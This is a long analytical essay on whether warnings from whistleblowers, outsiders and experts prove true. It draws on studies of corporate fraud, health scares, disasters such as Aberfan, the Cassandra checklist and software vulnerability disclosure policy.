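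Other claims remain unproven. In 2024 Sam Salehpour, a Boeing engineer, told the Senate that workers had forced sections of the 787 together, leaving gaps that could make the fuselage fail early. Part of his account was true, since Boeing had already halted deliveries for many months over gaps that were too wide. But the company said extensive testing had shown no early fatigue. Ed Pierson, a former manager at the 737 factory, had warned in 2018 that exhausted workers were making mistakes. He argues that faulty production led to the sensor failures in the two MAX crashes. Ethiopia's investigators blamed the bad sensor readings in the second crash on electrical faults from production, but American and French investigators thought a bird had probably hit the sensor. When Barnett and Dean died within two months of each other in 2024, rumours of murder spread. Police concluded that Barnett had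 killed himself, and Dean died of an infection.

The confirmed claims were mostly about things the whistleblowers or their colleagues had seen, such as missing parts, bad holes and gaps in paperwork. Claims about how a structure would age or what had caused a crash went beyond what anyone could observe on the factory floor. It is also unclear how much effect the whistleblowers had. The FAA limited 737 production only after the panel blew out, and reports to the agency about Boeing rose from 11 in 2023 to 126 in the first five months of 2024. The accident seems to have encouraged whistleblowers at least as much as whistleblowers had prompted regulators to act.

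### Who exposes corporate fraud

The best count of how often insiders expose wrongdoing comes from finance. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) traced who first exposed each fraud reported between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets (Business Ethics, *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?*, 2010). The published version covers 216 cases. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, the media 13 per cent, industry regulators 13 per cent, auditors 10 per cent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose job is to police such fraud, 7 per cent.

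Financial rewards encouraged employees to expose fraud. Someone who reveals fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep part of what it recovers. Such suits are common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds there, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. In an earlier draft, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) reported that these rewards had not increased the number of frivolous suits. Outside health care, employees had good reason to keep quiet. Of the whistleblowers whose names became public, 82 per cent said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed.

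The sample contains only frauds that somebody exposed. In later work, the same economists estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light. The sample came mainly from shareholder lawsuits and left out those that courts had dismissed, so an employee who made a false accusation would not appear in it. Fraud also leaves accounts that a court can examine, but a weak bulkhead may never fail, so a correct warning about it may never be confirmed.

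Most employees who report a concern do so inside the company. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch obtained records of more than 1.2 million internal reports from a firm that runs hotlines for American companies. After adjusting for size and other differences, they found that companies with one standard deviation more reports had about 7 per cent fewer lawsuits and 20 per cent lower settlements over the next three years. The hotline may have let managers fix problems early, but a well-run company would probably both encourage reports and attract fewer lawsuits, and the study cannot fully separate these explanations. It also did not measure injuries.

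### The whistleblowers who were wrong

The main weakness of all this evidence is that mistaken whistleblowers, like other people who raise false alarms, leave few records. If an engineer warns that a seal will fail, is overruled, and the seal then holds for thirty years, no presidential commission calls the engineer to testify. Nobody knows how many engineers objected to earlier shuttle launches that went well.

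In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, issued one of the few mistaken warnings on record, and it became famous at the time. They calculated that permitted radiation from nuclear plants could cause 17,000 extra cancers a year, and later raised the figure to 32,000. Their position as insiders gave the claim special credibility, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Insiders have probably seen the data, but they can still misinterpret it. The calculation assumed that every American received the maximum permitted dose, which only people living at the fence of a nuclear plant could receive. Most radiation experts thought the real risk was far smaller. The AEC still proposed cutting the permitted releases about a hundredfold, partly to reassure the public.

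### What speaking up costs

Survey estimates of how often whistleblowers face retaliation vary widely. The US Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed about 42,000 federal employees in 2010. Of those who had reported wrongdoing and thought others knew they had, about a third said they had experienced or been threatened with reprisals. An Australian project led by A. J. Brown surveyed 7,663 public servants in 118 agencies, and 22 per cent of those who had reported wrongdoing said managers or colleagues had treated them badly. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American association, found much higher rates in its surveys of employees. Among those who had reported misconduct, the share who said they had faced retaliation rose from 44 per cent in 2017 to 79 per cent in 2020.

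Employers are unlikely to have become that much more vindictive in three years, so some of the increase may come from changes in the survey. All three surveys also depend on whistleblowers' own views of why they didn't get a promotion or a good rating. The two surveys of public servants mostly miss people who left their jobs after a dispute, which would make those figures too low. A typical report, perhaps about a colleague's expenses, probably does the whistleblower little harm, but publicly accusing the whole company appears to be much more dangerous, judging by the 82 per cent figure from the fraud cases.

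### How pilots report mistakes safely

Speaking up about safety problems became less risky in aviation after an airliner flew into a hill near Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake at the same place, but their company had warned only its own pilots. The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the reports and began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

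A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts with aviation experience read it, call the reporter if they need more detail, then remove anything that could identify the person. NASA sends back a dated strip as proof of the report. If the FAA later finds that the reporter broke a rule, it will normally waive the penalty as long as the breach was accidental, the reporter filed within ten days and the reporter has no other recent violations. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA reports urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can fix them, and publishes anonymous accounts for researchers and crews.

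A telephone call lets the recipient of an anonymous warning ask for details. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was revising its cooling rule in the 1980s, an unnamed person in the nuclear industry wrote that the rule was unsound and that expert insiders would be afraid to comment. Nobody could ask the writer for specifics, and the commission dismissed the objection for lacking them, according to the Federal Register.

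NASA has received about two million reports. The reports can't be used to measure how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to report and some do so mainly to avoid a penalty. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but nobody has worked out how much of the improvement is due to the reporting system. The system also suits some warnings better than others. A pilot who admits to misreading a chart is one of thousands who might have done so, and accuses nobody else. Boisjoly was one of a handful of engineers who knew the O-rings well, and his managers would have recognised his warning even without his name on it.

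## Counts of past warnings that proved true or false

People remember Boisjoly's warning because the joint failed. To learn how often such warnings are right, a researcher needs a list compiled without regard to how each warning turned out, and must wait long enough to see which hazards were real. Most lists contain only disasters or only scares, so their totals are not comparable.

### Thirty-one health warnings, thirty years on

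The sociologist Allan Mazur came closest to a count of true and false warnings in *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), which looked back at 31 health warnings that had become public controversies in the United States between 1948 and 1971. He took them from a 1977 collection by Edward Lawless, who had chosen them because people argued about them, whether or not the danger was real. They included warnings about thalidomide, asbestos, X-rays, mercury pollution and the flavouring MSG, according to Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004).

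Mazur judged 18 of the warnings true and 13 false, based on about 30 years of further research into whether each hazard was real. He used old cases because expert opinion on many of them had changed since Lawless wrote. He knew his verdicts could be disputed, since experts can legitimately disagree, opponents of a technology nearly always rate its risks higher than its supporters do, and a sceptic could say that any verdict comes down to politics.

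That is 58 per cent, much higher than anyone should expect for outside claims in general. But Lawless's cases had already got past reporters and editors and held the public's attention long enough for a researcher to write them up. Nobody collected the claims that newspapers rejected. The sample is also so small that, even if Lawless had picked cases at random, 18 out of 31 would be compatible with a true share of about 41 to 74 per cent.

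Mazur's most useful result is that warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognised institution were true more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or citizen advocates. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book in Resources, quotes his conclusion that valid warnings and false alarms usually looked different "from their earliest moments".

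These results don't necessarily count against outsiders, because university scientists are usually outsiders too, and government officials, who did much worse, are often insiders. The reliable sources had usually done research on the hazard, which is close to what Collins and Evans call contributory expertise. Mazur's method may explain part of the gap, because he judged the warnings by later scientific opinion, and scientists may favor claims from laboratories like their own. That probably doesn't explain all of a twofold difference.

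Warnings were also more likely to be true when they appeared on their own than when the news was already full of other health threats. This is probably because reporters and readers who have just been through one scare need less evidence to take another seriously.

Mazur found that warnings that sources or journalists had worked hard to promote were "no more or less likely to be valid" than those with routine coverage. With only 31 cases, he could easily have missed a modest difference, though probably not a large one. Nader's campaign fits the pattern, since the same book and headlines spread both a sound argument about crash protection and a weak one about the Corvair.

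### Rachel Carson against the odds

*Silent Spring* (1962) had neither feature that Mazur associates with true warnings. In it, Rachel Carson argued that the careless use of pesticides, above all DDT, was killing birds and might be killing people. She had a master's degree in zoology and had worked for the government's wildlife service, but by then she made her living as a writer. Mazur treats her as a journalist and a citizen, not a research scientist.

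Her warning came amid others. Her readers remembered the cranberry scare of 1959, when the government announced shortly before Thanksgiving that some of the crop contained a weedkiller that caused cancer in rats. They had also just learned that thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects. Mazur judges the cranberry alarm false and the thalidomide alarm true.

Carson was right that DDT harms birds. Researchers later showed that a breakdown product of DDT thins the eggshells of eagles and falcons, so the eggs crack in the nest. The evidence that DDT causes cancer in people is weaker, although the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed it as a probable cause in 2015.

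In 1972, the US government banned nearly all use of DDT on crops. Bald eagles in the 48 contiguous states recovered from fewer than 500 nesting pairs in 1963 to nearly 10,000 by 2006, helped by laws that protected the birds and their habitat. A similar gain in human health is much harder to show. The American ban did not stop other countries from spraying DDT against the mosquitoes that spread malaria, and mosquitoes were becoming resistant to DDT before Carson wrote about it. Critics have nonetheless blamed her for deaths from malaria.

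Carson is less of an exception to Mazur's rule than she seems, because she relied on research by scientists such as the biologists who had found robins dying on a Michigan campus after crews sprayed the elms. They were doing ordinary research at a recognised institution, and few people outside their field had noticed it. The warning would have supported Mazur's rule if he had classified it by who made the observations. Carson translated the scientists' work for the public, while the Cumbrian farmers had no translator.

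### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of safety regulation have listed scares that they believe led to needless rules. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 such cases and accepted only four as false alarms. They wrote for a European Environment Agency series that argues for the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act on plausible signs of serious harm without waiting for proof. The first volume in the series contained only missed warnings. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none that they thought suitable.

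Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, found the 88 cases by searching the literature and interviewing experts. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk, for example with a ban, restriction or warning label, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. They set "high confidence" at 67 per cent or more. For evidence, they looked first for reviews by international bodies, then for reviews by national agencies, and then for journal articles. They usually rejected cases on which expert bodies disagreed.

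| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulation followed | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics ignored other risks from the same source | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

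Some of the rejections are easy to accept. The critics had listed acid rain, ozone depletion and second-hand smoke as false alarms, so their judgement on other cases deserves little trust. But many of the other rejections follow from the definition.

The discredited claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism is the clearest example of a harmful false alarm that a count will miss if it includes only alarms that led to regulation. The claim spread after Andrew Wakefield and colleagues described 12 children in The Lancet in 1998. In 2004, ten of the paper's authors withdrew their support for its suggestion of a link. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so Hansen and Tickner call the case an "unregulated alarm" and leave it out of their count, even though fewer British parents had their children vaccinated after the claim spread.

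Requiring high confidence excludes even more cases, because proving that something is harmless is very hard. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. Most harmless products that regulators restrict will therefore remain "uncertain" for a long time. If all 32 uncertain risks turned out not to exist, the number of false alarms could rise from 4 to as many as 36. Later research has reduced the doubt about mobile phones, which were in this group because there was too little evidence on people who had used them for more than ten years. In 2024 Ken Karipidis and colleagues reviewed that research for the World Health Organization and found no link with brain cancer, even among long-term users.

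In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected that Hansen and his co-authors had called highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. One of their reasons was that a company had contaminated its own product, apparently a reference to benzene in Perrier water. Cox said they had also treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values, and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. By such standards, he argued, even a nonexistent risk can count as real, which may be why they found so few false alarms.

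The objection seems right, though it fits Perrier much better than it fits second-hand smoke or the ozone layer. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Cancer researchers have had a similar dispute. *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives* replied to scientists who thought their field especially prone to false alarms. It argued that these scientists had given few examples and had ignored the real hazards that studies can miss.

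Some cases remain unsettled even long afterward. Hansen and Tickner cite Mazur as the source for seven of the alleged false alarms, and do not accept that any of the seven was a false alarm. They class mercury in fish and MSG as real risks, and the danger from the cranberries as still uncertain.

They also conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, but their evidence cannot show this. They looked only at examples put forward by critics, and four of those 88 passed a strict test for false alarms. Estimating how often precaution is a mistake would require taking a sample of precautionary rules and checking each one.

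### A false alarm raised by insiders

Hansen and Tickner's four cases also provide little evidence about outsiders, because none seems to have begun with a campaigner. The US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn in 1971 because it expected a fungus to ruin the harvest, but the fungus did not. Regulators required warning labels on saccharin after it caused bladder cancer in rats, through a mechanism that does not seem to operate in humans. The Food and Drug Administration held back food irradiation after animal studies raised concerns, and consumer groups later kept up the opposition.

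The costliest of the four began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. Government experts also believed that major epidemics occurred roughly every eleven years and that one was due. One of their advisers suggested making a vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the advisory committee never properly discussed the idea. President Ford decided to vaccinate the entire country.

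Officials stopped the programme in December, after about 40 million people had received the vaccine. They had found that Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, was at least five times as common among vaccinated people, and they knew of 107 cases of the disease, six of them fatal. The epidemic never came. The federal government spent more than $100 million on the programme and another $83 million on compensation.

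The outsiders in this case were sceptics. Ralph Nader's Health Research Group said that everyone was being too alarmist, and hinted at a plot to waste taxpayers' money. British researchers had infected six volunteers with the virus, and only four developed even minor symptoms. Hansen and Tickner still think the decision was defensible given what scientists knew, but they fault the officials for hiding disagreement.

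### Aberfan and the evidence from disasters

In 1976, Barry Turner compared three disasters by working backwards from official inquiries: the collapse of a coal tip at Aberfan in South Wales, a train's collision with a road transporter at Hixon in Staffordshire, and a fire at a leisure centre on the Isle of Man. His list of common causes, quoted in the retrospective *Barry Turner*, includes rigid beliefs within institutions, "neglect of outside complaints" and a tendency to play down danger as it emerges. Turner called the years before a disaster its incubation period, when events that contradict accepted beliefs about a hazard accumulate without anyone noticing or understanding them.

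The National Coal Board had piled colliery waste on the mountainside 500 feet above the village of Aberfan. At 9.15 a.m. on 21 October 1966, one of the tips began to slide. Springs beneath it had turned the waste to liquid, and about 100,000 tons of it buried a farm, a junior school and nearby houses, killing 144 people, including 109 children and five teachers at the school.

The Board's chairman, Lord Robens, blamed the disaster on a spring that he said was unknown. *Lessons from the Aberfan disaster and its aftermath* (McLean, 2009) points out that villagers had known about it all their lives and that the springs were marked on the Ordnance Survey map. The tips had also slid in 1944 and 1963. Merthyr council had complained to the Board about "Danger from Coal Slurry being tipped at the rear of the Pantglas Schools". The council's engineer had written that the slurry was too fluid, and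 the slope too steep, for the waste to stay in place through the winter. One of the Board's engineers falsely said he had inspected the tip after the complaint.

The council had much of what should make an outsider effective. The evidence was visible, anyone with a map could check part of it, and the council's engineer could write to the Board's engineers in technical terms. But the council could not make the Board act. McLean describes the Board as a "state within a state" in South Wales, while Merthyr was the smallest authority of its kind in the country. Most of the inspectors had risen through the pits and shared the outlook of the people they regulated. The warning was correct, but practice changed only after the disaster, when engineers removed or stabilised the tips on the South Wales hillsides.

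Aberfan shows what can happen when an organisation ignores a complaint, but it can't show how often complaints are right. Suppose a country has 1,000 coal tips, residents complain about 200 of them, and ten tips later slide, including eight of those 200. An inquiry into the slides would find that officials had ignored complaints in 80 per cent of cases. But 192 of the 200 tips that residents complained about, or 96 per cent, did not slide.

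The complaints in this invented example would still be very useful, because a tip that had drawn one would be 16 times as likely to slide as a tip that had not (4 per cent against 0.25 per cent). The Board should therefore inspect those tips first. But nobody could work this out from inquiries into the ten slides alone, because it also requires records of the tips that did not slide. The American sociologist Charles Perrow made the same criticism of accident investigations, which examine "only systems that failed". Turner warned against judging officials too harshly in hindsight.

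Research on scares can have the opposite bias. *Health Scares* reviews unfounded or exaggerated fears about subjects such as wind turbines, vaccines and fluoridated water. Because it selects for such fears, it can help explain how they spread, but it can't show how often public fears are justified.

### A checklist for credible warners

Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, who had both worked on the US National Security Council, wanted officials to recognise correct warnings in time. Their book *Warnings* (2017) begins with experts who were ignored before events such as Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima accident. They call such an expert a Cassandra, after the woman in Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed. From these cases they drew up a checklist of 24 factors, according to Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*. An analyst judges each factor subjectively,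 without a formula. Clarke explained the four headings in an interview with Big Think:

- The Cassandra is a recognised expert who relies on data, has usually never predicted a disaster before and feels personally responsible for raising the alarm. Many come across as obsessive.
- The decision makers may have other priorities, lack the training to understand the warning or be unsure whose job it is to respond.
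- The issue may be complex, sound absurd, demand enormous changes or involve something that has never happened before.
- The critics may dispute the expert's data, which Clarke considers a proper argument, or simply dismiss the warning. Some are paid to do so.

The checklist mixes reasons to think a warning is true with reasons people might ignore it. Expertise and good data are of the first kind, and Mazur's results support giving them weight. An abrasive manner, an absurd-sounding danger and a distracted official help explain why people might ignore a true warning, but they are just as common when the warning is false. The inventor of a perpetual-motion machine, for example, may also be obsessive and ridiculed. Clarke and Eddy drew their checklist mainly from warnings that had come true, so they had little chance to notice this.

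Peter McCluskey, an investor, tested Clarke and Eddy's checklist in Bayesian Investor's *Book review*. He began with one of the book's own examples, Harry Markopolos, who went to the Securities and Exchange Commission six times with evidence that Bernard Madoff was running a huge fraud. McCluskey scored the Cassandra high, the decision makers moderate, and the warning and the critics low. He concluded that the checklist would have led him to give Markopolos's correct warning fairly low priority. Clarke and Eddy might score the case differently, but that would mean the result depends on who uses the checklist.

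McCluskey also started to apply the checklist to warnings from outside the book, about Al Qaeda's plans in the late 1990s, undiagnosed thyroid disease, a shortage of internet addresses and the dangers of dihydrogen monoxide. He kept arriving at "maybe". Dihydrogen monoxide is a joke name for water, so a useful checklist should have ruled out that warning at once. These were one reader's informal scores, and he gave up on the detailed analyses because he kept running into the same doubts.

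McCluskey's stronger objection is to the book's choice of cases. The book praises an analyst who foresaw Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008, but thousands of similarly competent people issue warnings about companies. McCluskey picks investments for a living and ignores most of these warnings because he can't tell the good ones from the bad. The Fukushima chapter offers a better comparison, because the managers of another Japanese nuclear plant listened to a similar tsunami warning and protected their plant. The only difference McCluskey could find in the book between the two experts was that the successful one had perhaps been louder or more confident.

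In the second half of the book, Clarke and Eddy discuss seven future dangers, including asteroid strikes, pandemics and artificial intelligence. Their candidate on AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who helped found AI safety. He believes a machine much more intelligent than people could wipe out humanity unless its designers give it the right values from the start, and he expects the designers to fail. In an article for GeekWire, Clarke and Eddy ask whether he is a modern-day Cassandra but do not answer.

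Yudkowsky is a poor match for the person they describe. He did not run a programme that collected data and suddenly see an alarming pattern in it, and AI risk has been his life's work. He told them that superintelligence might be five, forty or sixty years away and that nobody could know. His warning is a much better match for the checklist's reasons for ignoring a warning: the danger is unprecedented, sounds like a film plot and would be very expensive to address. None of this supports his argument, but it doesn't count against it either, because nobody could have collected data on a machine that did not yet exist.

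McCluskey thinks Clarke and Eddy's chapter describes Yudkowsky's concerns fairly well but finds two errors. They claim that nearly every expert expected an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in machine intelligence, within seventy years. McCluskey replies that fewer than half did, and that they may have confused it with human-level AI. He also objects that they attribute to Yudkowsky a plan for "checks and balances", which he compares to mice trying to control humans by the same method.

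### Different samples, different questions

| Work | What it sampled | What the sample can show |
|---|---|---|
| Mazur | 31 health warnings that became public controversies | Which kinds of publicised warning tend to be true |
| Hansen and Tickner | 88 cases that critics called false alarms | How many of the critics' examples meet a strict definition |
| Turner | Disasters that led to official inquiries | What organisations overlooked before a disaster |
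| Clarke and Eddy | Mainly correct warnings that people ignored | Why people ignore correct warnings |

Only Mazur's sample includes both true and false warnings chosen without regard to the outcome, so his results are the best guide to what distinguishes them. Based on those results, it seems worth asking whether the person behind a new warning, or someone that person relies on, has done research on the hazard. For the same reason, his 31 cases would make a good test of Clarke and Eddy's checklist. People who did not know the outcomes could score each warning using only what the public knew at the time. If the true warnings did not score higher than the false ones, officials would have little reason to use the checklist.

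## Independent security researchers and the effect of publishing flaws

Mazur needed thirty years of further research to judge 31 health warnings. A claim about a software flaw is usually much quicker to check, because the maker can run the program and test for the flaw. Public databases also list thousands of flaws with the dates they were reported and fixed, so the statistics on outsiders are better for software than for cars, water or medicine. But criminals can use published flaws too, so security specialists have argued since the 1990s about whether the people who find flaws should publish them, and even about whether looking for flaws makes software safer.

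### From threats to invitations

In the early 1990s people who found a flaw could report it to the maker or to CERT, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and wait. Shostack + Friends Blog mentions one report that sat with Sun Microsystems and CERT for two years. Bugtraq, a mailing list started in 1993, gave impatient researchers an alternative. USENIX (1999) describes it as an open forum for full disclosure, the practice of immediately publishing everything about a flaw. Makers complained that they had been given no chance to fix the problem first. According to Duo Security's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*, the security engineer Marcus Ranum argued that professionals should keep flaws secret and stop releasing attack tools.

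Publishing also carried a legal risk. When Adam Shostack found a flaw in a product made by the company Security Dynamics, he talked to a lawyer, took some code out of his paper and told the company only once the paper had gone to press. The company responded courteously. In 2002, however, Hewlett-Packard accused a research group called SnoSoft of breaking copyright and computer-crime law after someone posted attack code for a flaw the group had found. PCWorld's *HP, Bug-Hunters Declare Truce* (2002) reports that Hewlett-Packard apparently backed down after its chief executive received many complaints, some from her own employees.

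By then Congress had asked hackers for advice. The L0pht was a group in Boston that looked for flaws in commercial software and published them. Decipher's *Thirty Minutes or Less* (2025) reports that newspaper and magazine articles made the group known outside the hacker community, and that people working behind the scenes in Washington suggested lawmakers talk to it. On 19 May 1998 seven members testified before the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee, whose chairman introduced them as a "hacker think tank". They said that they could make the whole internet unusable for a couple of days with 30 minutes' work, and that security was bad because software makers were not liable for their products (Senate Governmental Affairs Committee, 1998).

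CBS News' *Hackers* reported at the time that some experts thought the 30-minute claim might be hyperbole. Nobody has tested it, but the weakness the group had in mind, in how networks exchange information about where to send traffic, was real. In 2008 a Pakistani telecoms company trying to block YouTube at home accidentally cut it off around the world for about two hours. The hearing had less effect on practice. Congress did not make software companies liable for their flaws, and National Security Archive's *When Hackers Went to the Hill* (2019) finds that satellite security, one of the subjects discussed, has had little attention since. But the hearing did help make hackers respectable. Goerzen and Coleman, in *From subversives to CEOs*, describe how a hobbyists' scene of the 1990s produced many of the people who built the security industry. Few had credentials in security, which hardly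 existed as an academic subject, but they could do the work, which is what Collins and Evans call contributory expertise.

Most researchers and makers eventually settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. CERT adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000. In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, and gave makers 90 days. In January 2015 the team published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the patch (the update that fixes it), although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Google soon added a 14-day grace period for makers about to release a patch, and since 2021 it has usually held back technical details for 30 days after a patch so that users have time to install it. Google reported that makers took an average of 52 days to fix the team's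 discoveries in 2021, compared with about 80 three years earlier. There was no comparison group, so the deadline may not be the reason. Project Zero's researchers are outsiders to Microsoft, but they are also highly paid professionals with legal support from Google.

In spring 2016 the US Department of Defense ran a bug bounty called Hack the Pentagon, which paid for confirmed reports of flaws in some of its public websites. About 1,400 people signed up, and they found 138 flaws that the department confirmed, though most of their reports were not valid. The programme cost about $150,000, and the defence secretary, Ash Carter, estimated that a similar review by a contractor would have cost more than $1 million. That November the department published a policy that let anyone report flaws in its public websites without fear of prosecution, as long as they followed its rules.

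### What American law now allows

Two American laws had made this work risky. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and lets companies sue. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans bypassing the digital locks on copyrighted works. Congress was mostly thinking of films and music, but software is also copyrighted, so a researcher who bypassed a lock to read the code in a car or a pacemaker could break the law without copying anything.

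U.S. copyright law lets the Librarian of Congress grant exemptions from its ban on bypassing digital locks, for three years at a time. In October 2015, over carmakers' objections, the Librarian exempted good-faith security research on cars, voting machines, some medical devices and other consumer products, but delayed most of the exemption for a year. In 2018 the Librarian extended it to computers of nearly every kind. Researchers have to ask for renewal every three years, and the exemption covers only the act of bypassing a lock, so distributing a tool that does so can still be illegal.

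In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the computer-crime law, ruling in *Van Buren v. United States* that people who are entitled to see information on a computer do not break the law merely by looking it up for a forbidden purpose. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the law for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, try to avoid harming anyone, and use what they learn mainly to make that kind of product safer. It does not protect someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet.

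This is a charging policy, so a later administration could withdraw it, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or companies that want to sue. Federal prosecutors had rarely charged researchers acting in good faith, so the policy has probably reassured researchers more than it has changed their risk of prison. The fear of a lawsuit can still discourage a person with no employer to pay for a lawyer.

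### Why a deadline might speed up a patch

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), by the economists Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, explains why software makers might need a deadline for patching flaws. A faster patch costs the maker more because it has to take engineers off other work, but a slower one gives attackers more time to find the flaw and harm users. Let C(t) be the cost of having a patch ready by day t, and L(t) the users' losses from attacks if it is released that day. The best release day for society is the one that minimises C(t) + L(t). But the maker bears only a fraction λ of its users' losses, mostly through lost reputation and sales, so it minimises C(t) + λL(t) and releases the patch later than is best for society.

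Suppose that each day of delay in fixing a flaw costs users $100,000 and that the maker bears a fifth of that. The maker will then spend up to $20,000 to finish a day sooner, although doing so would save users $100,000. If a researcher publishes the flaw, more attackers will use it, and users' losses may rise to $500,000 a day. The maker's share would then be $100,000 a day, so it would spend as much to finish a day sooner as that day was worth to users before publication.

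In this example, the pressure on the maker also harms users, whose losses rise fivefold too. A deadline therefore works best when the threat of publication makes the maker finish in time. If the maker cannot finish by then, publication only helps attackers. This is why, in the model, setting a deadline is generally better than either publishing at once or keeping the flaw secret forever. The L0pht's proposal to make companies liable would address the same problem by raising λ directly, without helping attackers.

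### Tests of whether publication works

Arora and other co-authors then tested whether makers respond to publication. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), a conference version of the work, combined records from CERT and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. It used a survival model, a method medical researchers developed to study how long patients live. Here a flaw survives until the maker patches it, and the model estimates how publication, the severity of the flaw and the type of maker affect the chance of a patch on any given day. The method can also use flaws still unpatched when the data ended, which a simple average would have to leave out.

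An earlier version of *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made software makers 137 per cent more likely to patch a flaw on any given day, or about 2.4 times as likely, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The first figure does not mean that makers eventually fixed 137 per cent more flaws. The journal version found a similar effect, of nearly two and a half times, and consistent results in a second set of data. Makers responded more slowly to flaws that had not come through CERT, whose staff analysed reports and knew whom to contact at each company. This is some evidence that outsiders do better with a competent intermediary.

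The comparison is difficult, however, because researchers choose which flaws to publish. Derek Jones reanalysed data from 2001 to 2003 that the team had released. In The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), he found that published flaws in the raw data stayed unpatched for longer than those reported privately. He suggested that finders had reported the most dangerous flaws privately and that makers had fixed those first. After allowing for severity and other differences, he concluded that patches for privately reported flaws took 35 per cent longer to appear. He warned that the model behind this estimate fitted the data very poorly. A later version gave 63 per cent.

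Jones appears to have read his result backwards. In this kind of model, a factor above one means the patch comes sooner, and his average factor for private reports is about 1.35. His coefficients imply that private reports got faster patches in 2001 and 2002 but slower ones in 2003. His reanalysis therefore doesn't confirm the original finding, and it suggests the result depends heavily on how the model handles severity and the year. Publication probably leads makers to patch sooner, since they have an obvious reason to respond and the published study found the effect in two sets of data. But the size of the effect is uncertain, and the data are from before most large companies had a team to handle outside reports.

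A faster patch also protects only the people who install it. Two security companies, Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, studied 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports that when someone published exploit code (a working program that uses the flaw) before the patch came out, attackers got an average head start of 47 days. Companies then took longer to deal with the flaw even once a patch was available, so early publication did not seem to make them act faster. About a third of the flaws had public exploit code before a patch.

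According to the study, published exploit code also helps antivirus companies recognise attacks, so some of the apparent increase may be attacks that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Finders may also be more likely to publish code when a maker is ignoring them, and such makers' customers would be in trouble anyway. The sample included only flaws that had attracted attackers, so the study can't show how often early exploit code does no damage. It is still a good reason to separate announcing a flaw from publishing exploit code, which full disclosure combined. A researcher can put pressure on a maker by announcing that a serious flaw exists, without giving attackers a program that exploits it.

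### Whether finding flaws makes software safer

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla raised a more basic doubt, that reporting a flaw may do more harm than keeping it secret. If a researcher says nothing about a flaw, it does no harm unless an attacker also finds it. If the researcher reports it and the maker publishes a patch, attackers learn about the flaw from the announcement and use it against everyone who hasn't installed the patch.

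Rescorla compared the two choices using three quantities. The first, p, is the chance that an attacker would find the flaw independently. The second, Cpriv, is the damage that a small circle of attackers would do while they kept it secret. The third, Cpub, is the damage done after everyone knows. Publishing costs Cpub for certain, while silence costs Cpriv + Cpub with probability p. Publishing therefore reduces the expected damage only if:

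p × (Cpriv + Cpub) > Cpub

If secret attacks would do as much damage as public ones, publishing a flaw reduces harm only when the chance that an attacker would otherwise find it is more than half. Rescorla thought secret attacks usually did less damage, and that this chance was small because most programs contain so many flaws that two people seldom find the same one.

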